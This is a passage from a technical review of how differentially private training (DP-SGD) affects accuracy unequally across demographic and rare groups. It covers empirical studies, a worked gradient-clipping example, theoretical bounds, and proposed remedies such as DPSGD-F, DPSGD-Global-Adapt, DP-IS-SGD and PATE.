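The strictest setting, ε = 1.15, usually produced the gap between men and women closest to that of the non-private model. But in the dataset with 10% men, overall accuracy fell from 91.7% without privacy to 71.1%, and since the gap was about the same, both sexes must have lost roughly 20 points. Farrand and colleagues suggest that heavy noise makes all examples contribute about equally to training because it obscures the differences between them. With only 30 men, the strictest model did better on demographic parity than on equal opportunity.

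### When the majority loses more

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, found cases that contradict the simple rule. They trained logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network, on two census datasets, Adult (United States) and Dutch (Netherlands). They trained on each dataset as it was, and again after removing records to change the balance between the sexes. The privacy budgets ranged from ε = 2.66 to ε = 3.99.

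| Dataset | Group | Records | Non-private accuracy | Private accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | −7.4 |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | −2.8 |
| Adult, balanced | Men | 14,000 | 74.8% | 69.4% | −5.4 |
| | Women | 14,000 | 89.9% | 88.0% | −1.9 |
| Dutch, original | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | −15.3 |
| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | −4.7 |
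| Dutch, fewer women | Men | 30,000 | 83.4% | 74.8% | −8.6 |
| | Women | 10,000 | 70.6% | 46.6% | −24.0 |

In the original Adult data, men are the majority and lost more accuracy than women. In the original Dutch data, the two groups are equal in size, but men lost over three times as much accuracy as women, which turned a small advantage for men into a larger one for women. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the men's longer gradients, which clipping shortens more.

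The private models seem to have learned almost nothing from Adult, which is a simpler explanation for men's larger loss of accuracy. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and Demelius and colleagues report that 69% of the men and 88% of the women in Adult do not. A model that always answered "no" would therefore match the private models' accuracy almost exactly, and men would lose more because "no" is wrong for more of them. This outcome was avoidable at the same ε, since an altered version of DP-SGD lost only 2.9 points for men and 1.6 for women.

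Group size still mattered in the Dutch data. After Xu and colleagues removed two-thirds of the women, women lost 24 points of accuracy and men fewer than 9. The model's accuracy for women was then below the 50% expected from random guessing, perhaps because it applied a pattern that fits men.

### Text, audio and training for the worst-off group

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, extended the comparison to five datasets of images, text and sound, with ε at about 10, 5 and 1. They measured the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups and reported that adding privacy to ordinary training widened it on all five datasets.

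Their experiment with faces had the largest accuracy gap. The task was to detect blond hair in about 163,000 photographs, of which 1,387 (less than 1%) showed blond men. At ε = 0.99, overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.2%, while the gap grew from 55.6 to 77.0 points. Because there are so few blond men in the data, even a severe loss of accuracy for them barely lowers the average.

The evidence from other datasets is weaker. In a set of British customer reviews, with four groups of nearly equal size, the gap rose from 1.8 to 3.7 points on the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of relevant cases found. For blog posts, it rose from 10.8 to 13.6 points at ε of about 1, but it was larger, at 14.9 points, under the much looser privacy guarantee of ε = 9.25. The audio task used recordings of chief executives to predict how much their companies' share prices would fluctuate. The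 gap in squared error nearly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.57, but only 42 of the 375 training recordings had a female speaker.

Hansen and colleagues then replaced ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation, which aims to reduce the loss of the worst-performing group and requires knowing everyone's group during training. With this method, privacy appeared to help. On the hair-colour task, the gap fell from 51.4 points without privacy to 5.6 points at ε = 0.99, although overall accuracy also fell, from 95.3% to 87.3%.

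The paper reports that strict privacy made robust training fairer on four of five datasets, but only the hair-colour result is convincing. On the blog posts, the gap fell from 7.8 to 7.7 points, a change much smaller than the variation between runs. On American customer reviews, the overall F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.34. The gap widened on the audio task, the one exception.

Their explanation is that robust training works only with strong regularisation, meaning measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, and that the noise in DP-SGD has this effect. This is plausible, because earlier researchers had found that robust training needed heavy regularisation. But if it is right, adding ordinary regularisation to the non-private model, where Hansen and colleagues used very little, might have closed the gap without any privacy noise.

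### The dispute over tuning

In many of these experiments, researchers kept settings that suited ordinary training. Farrand and colleagues used batches of 32 images, and Hansen and colleagues used batches of 16 to 64, far smaller than those that suit DP-SGD. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (2023), Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues argue that such choices account for much of the reported unfairness. If they are right, researchers could correct that part of it by choosing better settings, without a new algorithm.

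The experiments compared three models on each of five tabular datasets, with subgroups defined by sex and race together. The models were a non-private model with its best settings, a private model with the same settings, and a private model with settings chosen for DP-SGD. Good settings mattered more than a large privacy budget. On Adult, overall AUC was 0.906 without privacy, 0.848 with the non-private model's settings at ε = 27, and 0.901 with settings tuned for DP-SGD at ε = 5.

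The tuned private model had a smaller AUC gap than the non-private model on three of the five datasets, a smaller demographic parity gap on all five and a smaller equalized odds gap on four. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD does not systematically worsen disparities. However, some of their figures are based on very few people. On Adult, the tuned model's equalized odds gap was exactly 80 points in all ten training runs, which suggests that it depends on a few cases in one very small subgroup.

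Demelius and colleagues re-examined these results and found that DP-SGD with copied settings had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, so there was little for tuning to correct. Tuning removed the increase on one of them, a newer census dataset on income, but not on the other, Adult.

They then ran their own tests on six datasets at ε = 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings for each private model. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points.

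| Dataset and task | Groups compared | Non-private | Private, copied settings | Private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | Men, women | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| LSAC, passing the bar exam | Men, women | 2.0 | 2.2 | see below |
| Compas, re-arrest | Men, women | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| ACSEmployment, having a job | With and without difficulty seeing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| CelebA, sex of a face | With and without glasses | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
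| MNIST, handwritten digits | 2s and artificially rare 8s | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

With copied settings, privacy significantly worsened the gap on Adult, Compas, CelebA and MNIST, though on Adult the change was only 0.7 points. Tuning significantly narrowed it on Adult, LSAC and Compas, and only on Compas did it remove the harm that privacy had done. LSAC had shown no significant harm to begin with. (The detailed results print its tuned gap as 9.2 points, which is presumably a misprint, since the paper counts it as an improvement.)

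The Compas results fit Santana de Oliveira and colleagues' diagnosis well. With copied settings, the private model was right 54.6% of the time, compared with about 52% for always answering "no re-arrest". Men and women are re-arrested at different rates, so a model that almost always gives the same answer will be more accurate for one sex than the other. Tuning produced a model that had learned something, and the extra gap disappeared.

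On the image tasks, however, tuning did not narrow the gap, although it raised overall accuracy on MNIST (from 89.8% to 91.9%) and CelebA. Poor settings therefore seem to explain why private training sometimes failed for nearly everyone, but not why it sometimes worked for most people and failed a small group.

That conclusion holds only for the settings that Demelius and colleagues tried, which included two batch sizes, 256 and 512. Much larger batches or pre-trained models might have done better. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, private and non-private models that are equally accurate overall have similar gaps between groups, including when they are trained from scratch.

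Demelius and colleagues still recommend tuning private models directly. Settings that worked well without privacy gave erratic results with it, whereas the most accurate private models tended to have similar accuracy gaps. Because of that similarity, the researchers expect little further benefit from tuning for fairness as well as accuracy.

The choice of measure adds to the disagreement. On ACSEmployment, private training with copied settings did not worsen the accuracy gap, but it widened the AUC gap from 3.5 to 4.5 points and the equalized odds gap from 41.8 to 47.7. Tuning improved none of the fairness measures on this dataset. On LSAC, only the gap in the area under the precision-recall curve worsened. This measure gives more weight than AUC to the share of positive predictions that are correct. Demelius and colleagues ran dozens of significance tests on five training runs per model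 without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of these results may be due to chance.

### Why tuning spends privacy

Suppose two learning rates perform almost equally well on a hospital's records, and one patient's record determines which one does better. The hospital then uses that learning rate to train its final model with DP-SGD, and publishes both. The privacy accounting for the final run covers what someone could learn about the patient from the model, but not what they could learn from the choice of learning rate. The leak is usually slight, but a formal guarantee has to cover the worst case.

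Santana de Oliveira and colleagues calculated the total privacy loss of their own procedure. They divided the data into five parts and trained on four at a time, so each record was used in four runs at ε = 5. Under the simplest rule, these losses add up to 20. The search through the settings added 2 and training the final model added 5, for a total of ε = 27. The corresponding factor, e²⁷, is more than 500 billion, so the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, even though the final run on its own satisfies ε = 5. They therefore trained their untuned private model in a single run at ε = 27.

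The estimate is deliberately cautious. Demelius and colleagues cite attack tests in which tuning leaked very little as long as the attacker could not control steps such as validation. Methods for private tuning exist, but they do not yet work well with standard practices such as dividing the data into parts and testing on each in turn.

Copying settings from a non-private model does not avoid the problem, because if the search for those settings used the sensitive data without noise, no ε covers that search. A fair comparison between tuned and untuned private training would include the privacy loss from finding the settings on both sides. The ε = 5 in Demelius and colleagues' experiments does not include this loss.

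### From a benchmark to harm in use

Comparisons that change only DP-SGD show that it can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. They don't show how often this would happen in real applications, because researchers chose or altered many of the datasets to make an effect easy to see. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues object in particular to minorities created by deleting records, such as the rare 8s in MNIST, and to experiments that confuse belonging to a group with having a certain label.

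Harm also depends on what people do with a prediction. Nobody suffers if a network mistakes a celebrity's hair colour, but wrongly predicting re-arrest could keep someone in jail, and failing to predict it could put other people at risk. The accuracy gap weights these two re-arrest errors equally. To measure harm, researchers would have to compare the decisions people make with a private model to those they make without it.

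## How clipping and noise act on rare examples, and the changes proposed

DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise without regard to group, but together these steps can remove most of a small group's influence on the model. Researchers have traced how this happens and proposed several changes to the algorithm.

### A worked batch

Suppose a batch has 100 examples. The 95 common ones each have a gradient of length 1, all in the same direction. The 5 rare ones each have a gradient of length 12, all in a second direction at right angles to the first. This difference in length is realistic because a gradient tends to be long when the model is badly wrong, and models usually learn common patterns first. The gradients add up to 95 in the common direction and 60 in the rare one, so their sum points 32° away from the common direction. The rare examples therefore have a large effect on the training step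 despite their small number.

Clipping at C = 1 leaves the common gradients unchanged and shortens each rare one from 12 to 1, so each rare example has a twelfth of its earlier influence on the sum. The sum becomes (95, 5), and its angle from the common gradients' direction falls from 32° to 3°.

DP-SGD then adds noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.8 in each direction when the noise multiplier is 0.8. The signal from the common examples is 119 times the size of this noise, and the signal from the rare ones is about 6 times. The noise also moves the model in every other direction. In a network with 431,000 parameters, the noise has a total length of about 525, more than five times the length of the clipped sum. These random movements partly cancel over many steps, but a weak signal needs more steps to stand out, and every step uses privacy budget.

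Real gradients are seldom at right angles. If rare and common examples share useful features, a step that helps one group also helps the other. This may be why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private model still recognised reptiles well after training on relatively few photographs of them.

### The test with 500 images of "8"

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested clipping and noise separately on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They cut the training images of "8" from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. They chose 8 because their non-private model missed it most often. A batch of 256 images then contained two or three 8s. The fully private version, with a clipping bound of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.8, had ε = 6.23.

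| Training method | Accuracy on "8" |
|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Clipping and noise each lowered accuracy by 4 points when used alone, but by 20 points when used together. On "2", a common digit, the fully private model was 98% accurate, compared with 99% for the non-private model.

Gradient lengths may explain why clipping and noise do so much more damage together than separately. With clipping alone, the model can still learn the 8s after it has learned the common digits, because the common digits' gradients become short and a few clipped 8s are then enough to change the direction of the step. In the worked batch, if the common gradients shrank to 0.05, the clipped sum would be (4.75, 5), at an angle of 46°. With noise alone, the gradients of the 8s stay long enough to outweigh the noise.

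With both clipping and noise, the 8s did not catch up. The noise kept the average gradients of the common digits above a length of about 11, so clipping presumably kept cutting nearly every gradient to length 1, and the 8s never had more influence than their 1% share of the batch. After 60 passes through the data, their average gradient still had a length of about 110. Further training did not reduce the gap. Larger batches did, but at a higher ε. With only 50 images of "8", the model could not learn the digit at all at ε below 10.

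A trainer can't solve the problem by dropping one of the two steps, since the privacy guarantee depends on both.

### How much loss comes from each step

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, approximate how one step of DP-SGD changes a group's average loss, then subtract the change an ordinary step would have made. The difference has one term for clipping and one for noise.

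The main term of the clipping part is

η × (g_a · g − g_a · ḡ),

where η is the learning rate, g_a is the group's average gradient, g is the average gradient of all the data, and ḡ is that average after clipping. The dot product g_a · g measures how fast a small step based on g lowers the group's loss. In the worked batch, g is (0.95, 0.60) and ḡ is (0.95, 0.05). For the common examples both products are 0.95, so clipping costs them nothing. For the rare ones the product falls from 7.2 to 0.6.

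The noise part is

½ × η² × s² × Tr(H_a),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient, and Tr(H_a) is the total curvature of the group's loss over all the parameters. Random movement does little harm where the loss is flat. Where the loss curves steeply upwards, it raises the loss on average.

For a simple linear classifier, the curvature at one example grows with 1 − Σp², where the p's are the probabilities the model gives to each label. With two labels, this quantity is 0.5 if the model is undecided and about 0.02 if it is 99% sure, so noise harms the undecided example about 25 times as much. This agrees with Mangold and colleagues' bound, in which examples near the decision boundary are the most exposed.

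Curvature and gradient length also grow with the size of an example's input values. Tran and colleagues found that examples with larger inputs tended to have longer gradients, and that groups with larger inputs were harmed more. Some of the harm may therefore depend on how engineers scale the data. If a hospital does not rescale laboratory values, patients with extreme values will tend to have the longest gradients and be harmed most by clipping.

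The clipping norm determines which part dominates, because a low norm makes the clipping part large and a high one requires more noise. Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which clipping must hurt one group more than another, assuming a convex loss. The condition is a weak test for small groups because it can miss harm to them. In the worked batch, the rare gradients would need a length of about 100 to meet it, but clipping clearly hurts the rare examples at a length of 12.

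Their remedy adds two penalties to the training objective. One grows when clipping affects a group differently from the whole population, and the other when a group's curvature differs from the average. To save computation, they replace the curvature with 1 − Σp². On a dataset from a bank's telephone marketing campaign, suitable penalty weights reduced each group's excess loss and the gap between the groups. But using the sensitive data to choose the weights reduces privacy, and the extra calculations slow down training.

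### Why the change of direction matters most

Clipping changes both the length and the direction of the summed gradient. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that the change of direction causes most of the harm. Raising the learning rate can make up for a step that is too short, but it can't correct a step in the wrong direction. This error accumulates because clipping repeatedly shortens the gradients of the same examples. Noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so it tends to average out.

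In the worked batch, clipping shortens the sum from 112 to 95. This shortening alone would reduce the rare examples' progress by 15%, while the change in direction alone would reduce it by 90%.

Esipova and colleagues separated the error in length from the error in direction in the same way on MNIST, again with few 8s and no noise. A model trained with only the error in length reached 99.0% accuracy on 2s and 93.5% on 8s. With only the error in direction, it reached 96.8% and 84.1%. They also measured both errors during training on other datasets, where the error in direction closely matched a lower bound they had derived. On Adult, the earlier condition from Tran and colleagues failed at every step to detect which group clipping was hurting, because it uses the lengths of gradients and ignores the angles between them.

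This is good evidence about clipping but weaker evidence that changes in gradient direction are the main cause of unfairness in DP-SGD as a whole. The MNIST comparison left out noise, and in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test the largest loss appeared only with both clipping and noise. Esipova and colleagues also acknowledge that no one can explain the final loss by adding up the errors of single steps.

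### A bound for a small neural network

Tran et al. and Esipova et al. assume a convex loss in their proofs comparing groups, but neural networks do not have one. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) prove a bound for a simple network with a non-convex loss. In their model, one part of each input contains a feature that reveals the label, and the other contains random background. Each class has a common feature and a rare one.

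Their central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, F, which is the length of the feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each step. For each group, the part of the bound on test loss that comes from privacy is proportional to

1 / (γ × Λ × F),

where γ is the group's share of the data and Λ is the clipping norm divided by the combined length of feature and background. A group can therefore do badly because its feature is weak, because clipping shortens its gradients a lot, or because it is small.

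These causes are less separate than they look. DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to the clipping norm, so the norm cancels out of the expression. With the batch size and noise multiplier fixed, what remains is proportional to

(1/γ) × (1 + background length / feature length).

Group size therefore always matters in this bound, while a stronger feature helps only up to a point. Clipping still appears in another part of the bound, which shrinks as the dataset grows. In Xu and Chen's test on artificial data, the background length is about 2. The best-placed group has a feature of length 4 and 44% of the data, and the worst-placed group has a feature of length 0.5 and 11%. The expression is about 13 times as large for the worst-placed group. Groups with weaker features did have higher losses, and the differences grew as noise increased.

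The bound also applies within a class. On MNIST at ε = 3, the digits that the private model misclassified were more often badly written, which fits the idea of a weak feature. Xu and Chen also shrank the digits by adding a border, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86% at the widest border. But smaller digits are harder for any model to classify, so privacy may not explain the whole drop.

An upper bound can be higher for one group without that group's actual loss being higher. Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, and this bound too rises as F or the group's share falls, but the constants in both bounds are unknown. The proof requires all features to be at right angles to one another, so no group can benefit from what the network learns about another group. To raise F, the paper recommends data augmentation (training on altered copies of each example) and freezing the neurons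 that contribute least to predictions.

### Which causes are necessary

Yao and Juarez reviewed 20 studies to judge which suggested causes are necessary for privacy to have a disparate impact. Unequal group sizes are not necessary, since DP-SGD widened the gap between the sexes even on the balanced version of Adult. Clipping isn't necessary either, because output perturbation can affect groups unequally without it. The disparity also doesn't require a particular choice of model and settings, because Sanyal and colleagues' theorem about minorities made up of many rare kinds holds for any model.

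The remaining factors are noise, which every private method needs in some form, and two conditions that Yao and Juarez consider probably necessary: a small dataset and groups at different distances from the decision boundary. A larger dataset requires less noise for the same ε, and noise changes more decisions near the boundary.

Both arguments hold better for noise than for clipping. If the batch in the worked example doubles in size with the same mix of examples, the clipped sum becomes (190, 10). The noise is weaker relative to the sum, but the angle is still 3°. Clipping also pushes the boundary consistently against the rare group, so that group could lose accuracy even if both groups started equally far from the boundary. A larger dataset therefore protects a small group reliably only if the trainer uses it to relax the clipping, or to train until the gradients of common examples have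 become short.

Yao and Juarez argue that the two conditions may be sufficient together because each is probably necessary. This does not follow, since a third condition may also be necessary. Their emphasis on the data is still useful, as it discourages the assumption that a group's small share of the records is what puts it at risk. They also point out that researchers have hardly tested how much each cause contributes relative to the others.

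### A separate clipping norm for each group

If clipping hurts groups with long gradients, one response is to give those groups a higher clipping norm. DPSGD-F, which Xu and colleagues proposed, is the altered algorithm that greatly reduced the losses on Adult. In each batch, it counts how many gradients in each group are longer than a base norm C₀, adds noise to the counts, and sets the norm for group k to

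C_k = C₀ × (1 + share of long gradients in group k / share of long gradients in the batch).

The noise added to the gradients depends on the highest of these norms, so the ε of the whole model still holds. The common groups, which have lower norms, receive stronger protection than ε guarantees, but their signal is weaker.

Xu and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with 500 images of "8", at ε = 6.55. They also tried a reweighting method that gives every digit equal total weight and DP-SGD with higher shared clipping norms. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost relative to non-private training.

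| Method | All digits | "2" | "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Reweighting, C₀ = 1 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| DPSGD-F, C₀ = 1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Reweighting made the losses equal by making them large for every digit. DPSGD-F made them nearly equal while keeping them much smaller. On the Dutch census data with fewer women, it also reduced the loss from 24.0 points to 4.4 for women and from 8.6 to 2.8 for men.

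But the table also shows that raising the shared clipping norm C from 1 to 5 removes most of the harm to "8". Part of this gain probably comes from faster learning, because a higher norm lets longer gradients through and so makes the steps larger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov kept C at 1 but used a learning rate five times as high, and their model lost 20 points on "8" instead of 68. Much of the original disparity was therefore due to the settings. DPSGD-F still did better on "8" than any of the shared norms, though it lost slightly more overall accuracy than C = 5 did.

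Tuning for average accuracy may not lead a trainer to the higher norm. Xu and colleagues give a simple bound on the total error that one private step introduces, for noise from a Laplace distribution:

C/ε + total length removed by clipping.

Here ε is the privacy budget for that step alone. In the worked batch at ε = 0.5, the bound is 24 with C = 12 and 57 with C = 1, so the higher norm is better. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 120 with C = 12 and 65 with C = 1, and the best choice is C = 1, which removes nearly all the influence of the rare examples. Under strict privacy, the clipping norm with the smallest total error can therefore be one that lets the model learn little from the small group.

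The rule in DPSGD-F is also crude because it counts long gradients without measuring how long they are. In the worked batch with C₀ = 1, it would set the clipping norm for the rare examples at 21, when 12 would be enough, and so add almost twice the necessary noise. If the common gradients were slightly longer than 1, every gradient would count as long, and both groups would get a norm of about 2. The counts are also unreliable for small groups. On MNIST, the noise in each count had a standard deviation of 8, while a batch contained only two or three images of the digit 8. This may be one reason Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, could not get good overall accuracy from DPSGD-F on three image datasets.

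### Rescaling every gradient by the same factor

Shortening all gradients by the same factor would avoid the change of direction. DPSGD-Global, which Bu and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make private training converge better, multiplies gradients by C/Z, where Z is a length that few or no gradients should exceed, and discards any that are longer than Z. Esipova and colleagues noticed that the discarded gradients would often belong to under-represented groups. Their version, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, shortens those gradients to C instead. It also adjusts Z during training, using a noisy count of the gradients that are near or above it.

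With Z = 12 and C = 1, the sum in the worked batch becomes (7.9, 5), and its angle stays at 32°. The common signal falls from 119 to 10 times the noise, while the rare signal stays at about 6 times the noise. Rescaling therefore restores the balance between the groups entirely by weakening the common signal.

Esipova and colleagues compared the methods on a version of MNIST with few 8s (ε = 5.90) and on celebrity photographs (ε = 2.49). For the photographs, the models classified each face by sex, and people wearing glasses were the smaller group. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

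| Method | "2" | "8" | Faces without glasses | Faces with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| DPSGD-F | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| DPSGD-Global | 90.6% | 62.0% | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

DPSGD-Global-Adapt did best for every group, but it did not remove the disparate impact. Privacy still lowered accuracy by about 19 points on the digit "8" and 6 on the digit "2", and by 5 points for people with glasses and fewer than 2 for people without them.

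The common groups also gained, which is surprising because rescaling weakens their signal. Standard DP-SGD was probably running with poor settings. The algebra supports this explanation: with plain SGD steps, DPSGD-Global-Adapt is the same as standard DP-SGD with clipping norm Z and a learning rate multiplied by C/Z, except that Z changes during training. The method can therefore be seen as an automatic search for a better clipping norm. This is useful, particularly because an ordinary search over norms uses up privacy budget, but a well-chosen fixed norm might achieve much of the same benefit.

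Demelius and colleagues retested the method on their six datasets because the original comparison had used one fixed collection of settings. With most settings on Adult, CelebA and ACSEmployment, the method was more accurate and fairer than DP-SGD. On Compas it made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy, and on MNIST it occasionally widened the accuracy gap. With settings tuned for accuracy, it significantly narrowed the gap on only two of the six datasets. They conclude that the method is a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD but not a robust solution.

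That verdict may be slightly too harsh. After tuning, DPSGD-Global-Adapt helped on only two datasets, CelebA and MNIST, but these were the image tasks where tuning DP-SGD itself had failed to narrow the gap. On several of the others, there was little or no harm to repair. Demelius and colleagues tried clipping norms of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 but none higher, while DPSGD-Global-Adapt can in effect use a higher norm, so their results can't show whether DP-SGD with a norm of 5 or 10 would have done equally well.

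### Sampling small groups more often

Kulynych and colleagues change which examples enter the batch and leave clipping as it is. Their algorithm, DP-IS-SGD, picks each record with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that groups are equally represented on average. This technique, importance sampling, often fails in ordinary deep learning because a large network can memorise the few examples of a small group, and training on them more often then does not improve performance on new cases.

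Differential privacy limits memorisation, so a model's behaviour on its training data should be close to its behaviour on new data. Kulynych and colleagues prove that for any measure between 0 and 1, the expected difference is at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

The theorem limits the difference to 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 the limit is more than 99.9 points, which rules out almost nothing. In practice, the difference grew as privacy weakened, but it was still small at much higher values of ε than the theorem would suggest.

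DP-IS-SGD needs more noise than standard sampling. Suppose the batches of 100 in the worked example come from 10,000 records, 500 of them rare. Standard sampling picks each record with probability 1%. To get 50 rare examples per batch, DP-IS-SGD must pick each rare record with probability 10%, and the privacy guarantee depends on the highest probability. The noise therefore has to increase tenfold, to 8, by the rule of thumb for ε. The clipped sum is then (50, 50), and both signals are about 6 times the noise.

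On celebrity photographs grouped by sex and hair colour, DP-IS-SGD reduced the difference between groups by 40 to 60 points for ε between 2 and 12, and lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points. Results on another set of faces were similar. On nature photographs the difference also shrank, but overall accuracy fell sharply, probably because the smallest group was so small that its sampling probability became very high. On Adult, DP-IS-SGD produced a smaller difference between groups than DPSGD-F at the same ε, but also lower overall accuracy.

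Some of the benefit for small groups does not require privacy. When privacy was not required, DP-IS-SGD reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst-served group of celebrities, compared with 82.4% for importance sampling with ordinary regularisation. Giving small groups more weight in the loss, also with ordinary regularisation, did better, reaching 89.0%.

### What the remedies cannot change

In the worked batch, the rare signal is about 6 times the noise under standard DP-SGD. The ratio is the same under uniform rescaling, importance sampling, and group-specific clipping with a norm of 12 for the rare examples. These three changes work by reducing the advantage of the common examples, which have more signal than they need.

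For a given ε, a higher clipping norm or sampling rate increases the noise as much as the signal. Over a training run, the signal grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the noise in proportion to the square root of that number. Under the rule of thumb for ε, the total signal from k similar records is therefore at most about kε times the noise, whatever the clipping norm or sampling rate. The product kε also limits every other private learner.

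### PATE and other alternatives

PATE, in which teacher models vote on labels for public examples, does not need to clip gradients. Yao and Juarez report that Uniyal and colleagues tested it on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, and found that it also affected groups unequally, but significantly less so than DP-SGD. Yao and Juarez know of no other study that compares DP-SGD with a different private algorithm under the same conditions.

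It is uncertain how far this advantage extends to very small groups. If 500 images of "8" were divided evenly among 250 teachers, each would have two. If a hospital had five patients with a rare condition, at most five teachers would train on a case, and the others could outvote them. PATE also needs unlabelled public data similar to the private data, which is hard to find in medicine.

Other proposals change the training procedure more drastically. FairDP trains a separate model for each group, with its own clipping, and combines the models as training proceeds. With randomised response, each person alters their own data at random before handing it over. In the studies Yao and Juarez review, this did not increase disparities and sometimes reduced them. However, it usually needs so much noise that the model is useful only with a very large number of contributors. For logistic regression,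 a penalty can keep groups at similar distances from the decision boundary while the algorithm adds noise to the training objective. This method does not extend to deep networks, because their decision boundary has no simple formula.

### Which methods need group labels

| Method | Needs group labels for training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on unequal clipping and curvature | Yes | Slow training, and weights to choose |
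| DPSGD-F | Yes | Noise follows the highest group norm |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | No | Weaker signal from common examples |
| DP-IS-SGD | Yes | Noise follows the highest sampling probability |
| PATE | No | Many models, and public data |

Labels such as race or diagnosis are often sensitive. Yao and Juarez note that European data protection law restricts collecting them and that companies tend to avoid doing so. Esipova and colleagues add that storing them exposes people to further risk if someone breaks into the system. A fairness method that needs these labels may therefore require an organisation to hold more sensitive data than it otherwise would.

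Methods based on labels also do not help a rare case outside the labelled small groups, and can weaken its signal relative to the noise. For example, a patient with an unusual condition may belong to a large, well-served subgroup. Under standard DP-SGD with C = 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.8, the signal from the patient's record can be up to 1.25 times the noise in one step. If DPSGD-F raises a small subgroup's clipping norm to 12 and leaves the large subgroup's at 1, the noise becomes twelve times as large for everyone, and the patient's signal falls to at most about a tenth of the noise.

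## Private fine-tuning and pre-training of large models

Most of the models described so far learned only from private data, through clipped and noisy gradients. Developers of large models usually pre-train on a big public dataset without privacy, then use DP-SGD only to fine-tune on the sensitive records. This could help small groups in two ways. A model that already recognises shapes and textures has less to learn from the few private examples of a rare case. It also needs fewer private steps, and by the rule of thumb for ε, taking a quarter of the steps at the same ε halves the noise in each averaged gradient.

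### Chest X-ray models that started from photographs

Berrada and colleagues pre-trained a 72-million-parameter image network on ImageNet-21K, a public set of 14 million ordinary photographs. They then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000). The network estimates the probability of findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The table gives its AUC, averaged over findings.

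| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 | Best published non-private model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% | 93.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% | 84.04% |

At ε = 8, private training lowered performance by 0.7 points on CheXpert and 1.6 on MIMIC-CXR. The MIMIC-CXR figure is more reliable because its test set has about 32,000 images, while CheXpert's has only 668. The best published models did better than both the private and non-private versions, but they combined several networks or used a more complicated design.

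Berrada and colleagues credit their results to four choices, given here in order of importance. They used a network without batch normalisation, a common component that DP-SGD rules out because it mixes information from different examples. They trained in large batches (4,096 X-rays), tuned the noise multiplier, and averaged the model's parameters over many steps. The clipping norm hardly affected performance as long as it was not too high, whereas raising it had helped greatly in the MNIST test with few 8s. Step size may explain the difference, because Berrada and colleagues divide each clipped gradient by the clipping norm, so a low norm does not slow learning.

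They then compared AUC gaps on MIMIC-CXR by sex, age, race and insurance type, and by sex combined with age or race, training each model 20 times. For individual subgroups, the gap was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller with privacy. The average difference was close to zero for both large and small subgroups, though it varied more among the small ones. Results were similar on CheXpert, which records only age and sex. Berrada and colleagues conclude that accurate private training need not worsen disparities.

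Their detailed results are a little less reassuring. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest gap for any age or insurance group was smaller with private training than without, but the largest gap for any race or sex was larger. These maximum gaps also grew as ε fell from 8 to 0.5.

### Limits of the subgroup comparison

AUC does not depend on the decision threshold, so it cannot show whether private training caused more missed diagnoses in one subgroup. Berrada and colleagues chose it to separate the effect of training from that of the threshold, and they advise practitioners to also consider other measures.

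The estimates for small subgroups are also uncertain. Training 20 times averages out the randomness of training, but all the models are tested on the same patients. If a subgroup has only a few ill patients in the test set, its AUC depends heavily on who they are. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that private training may be harmless to a subgroup only if the subgroup is above some minimum size, which would vary with the data.

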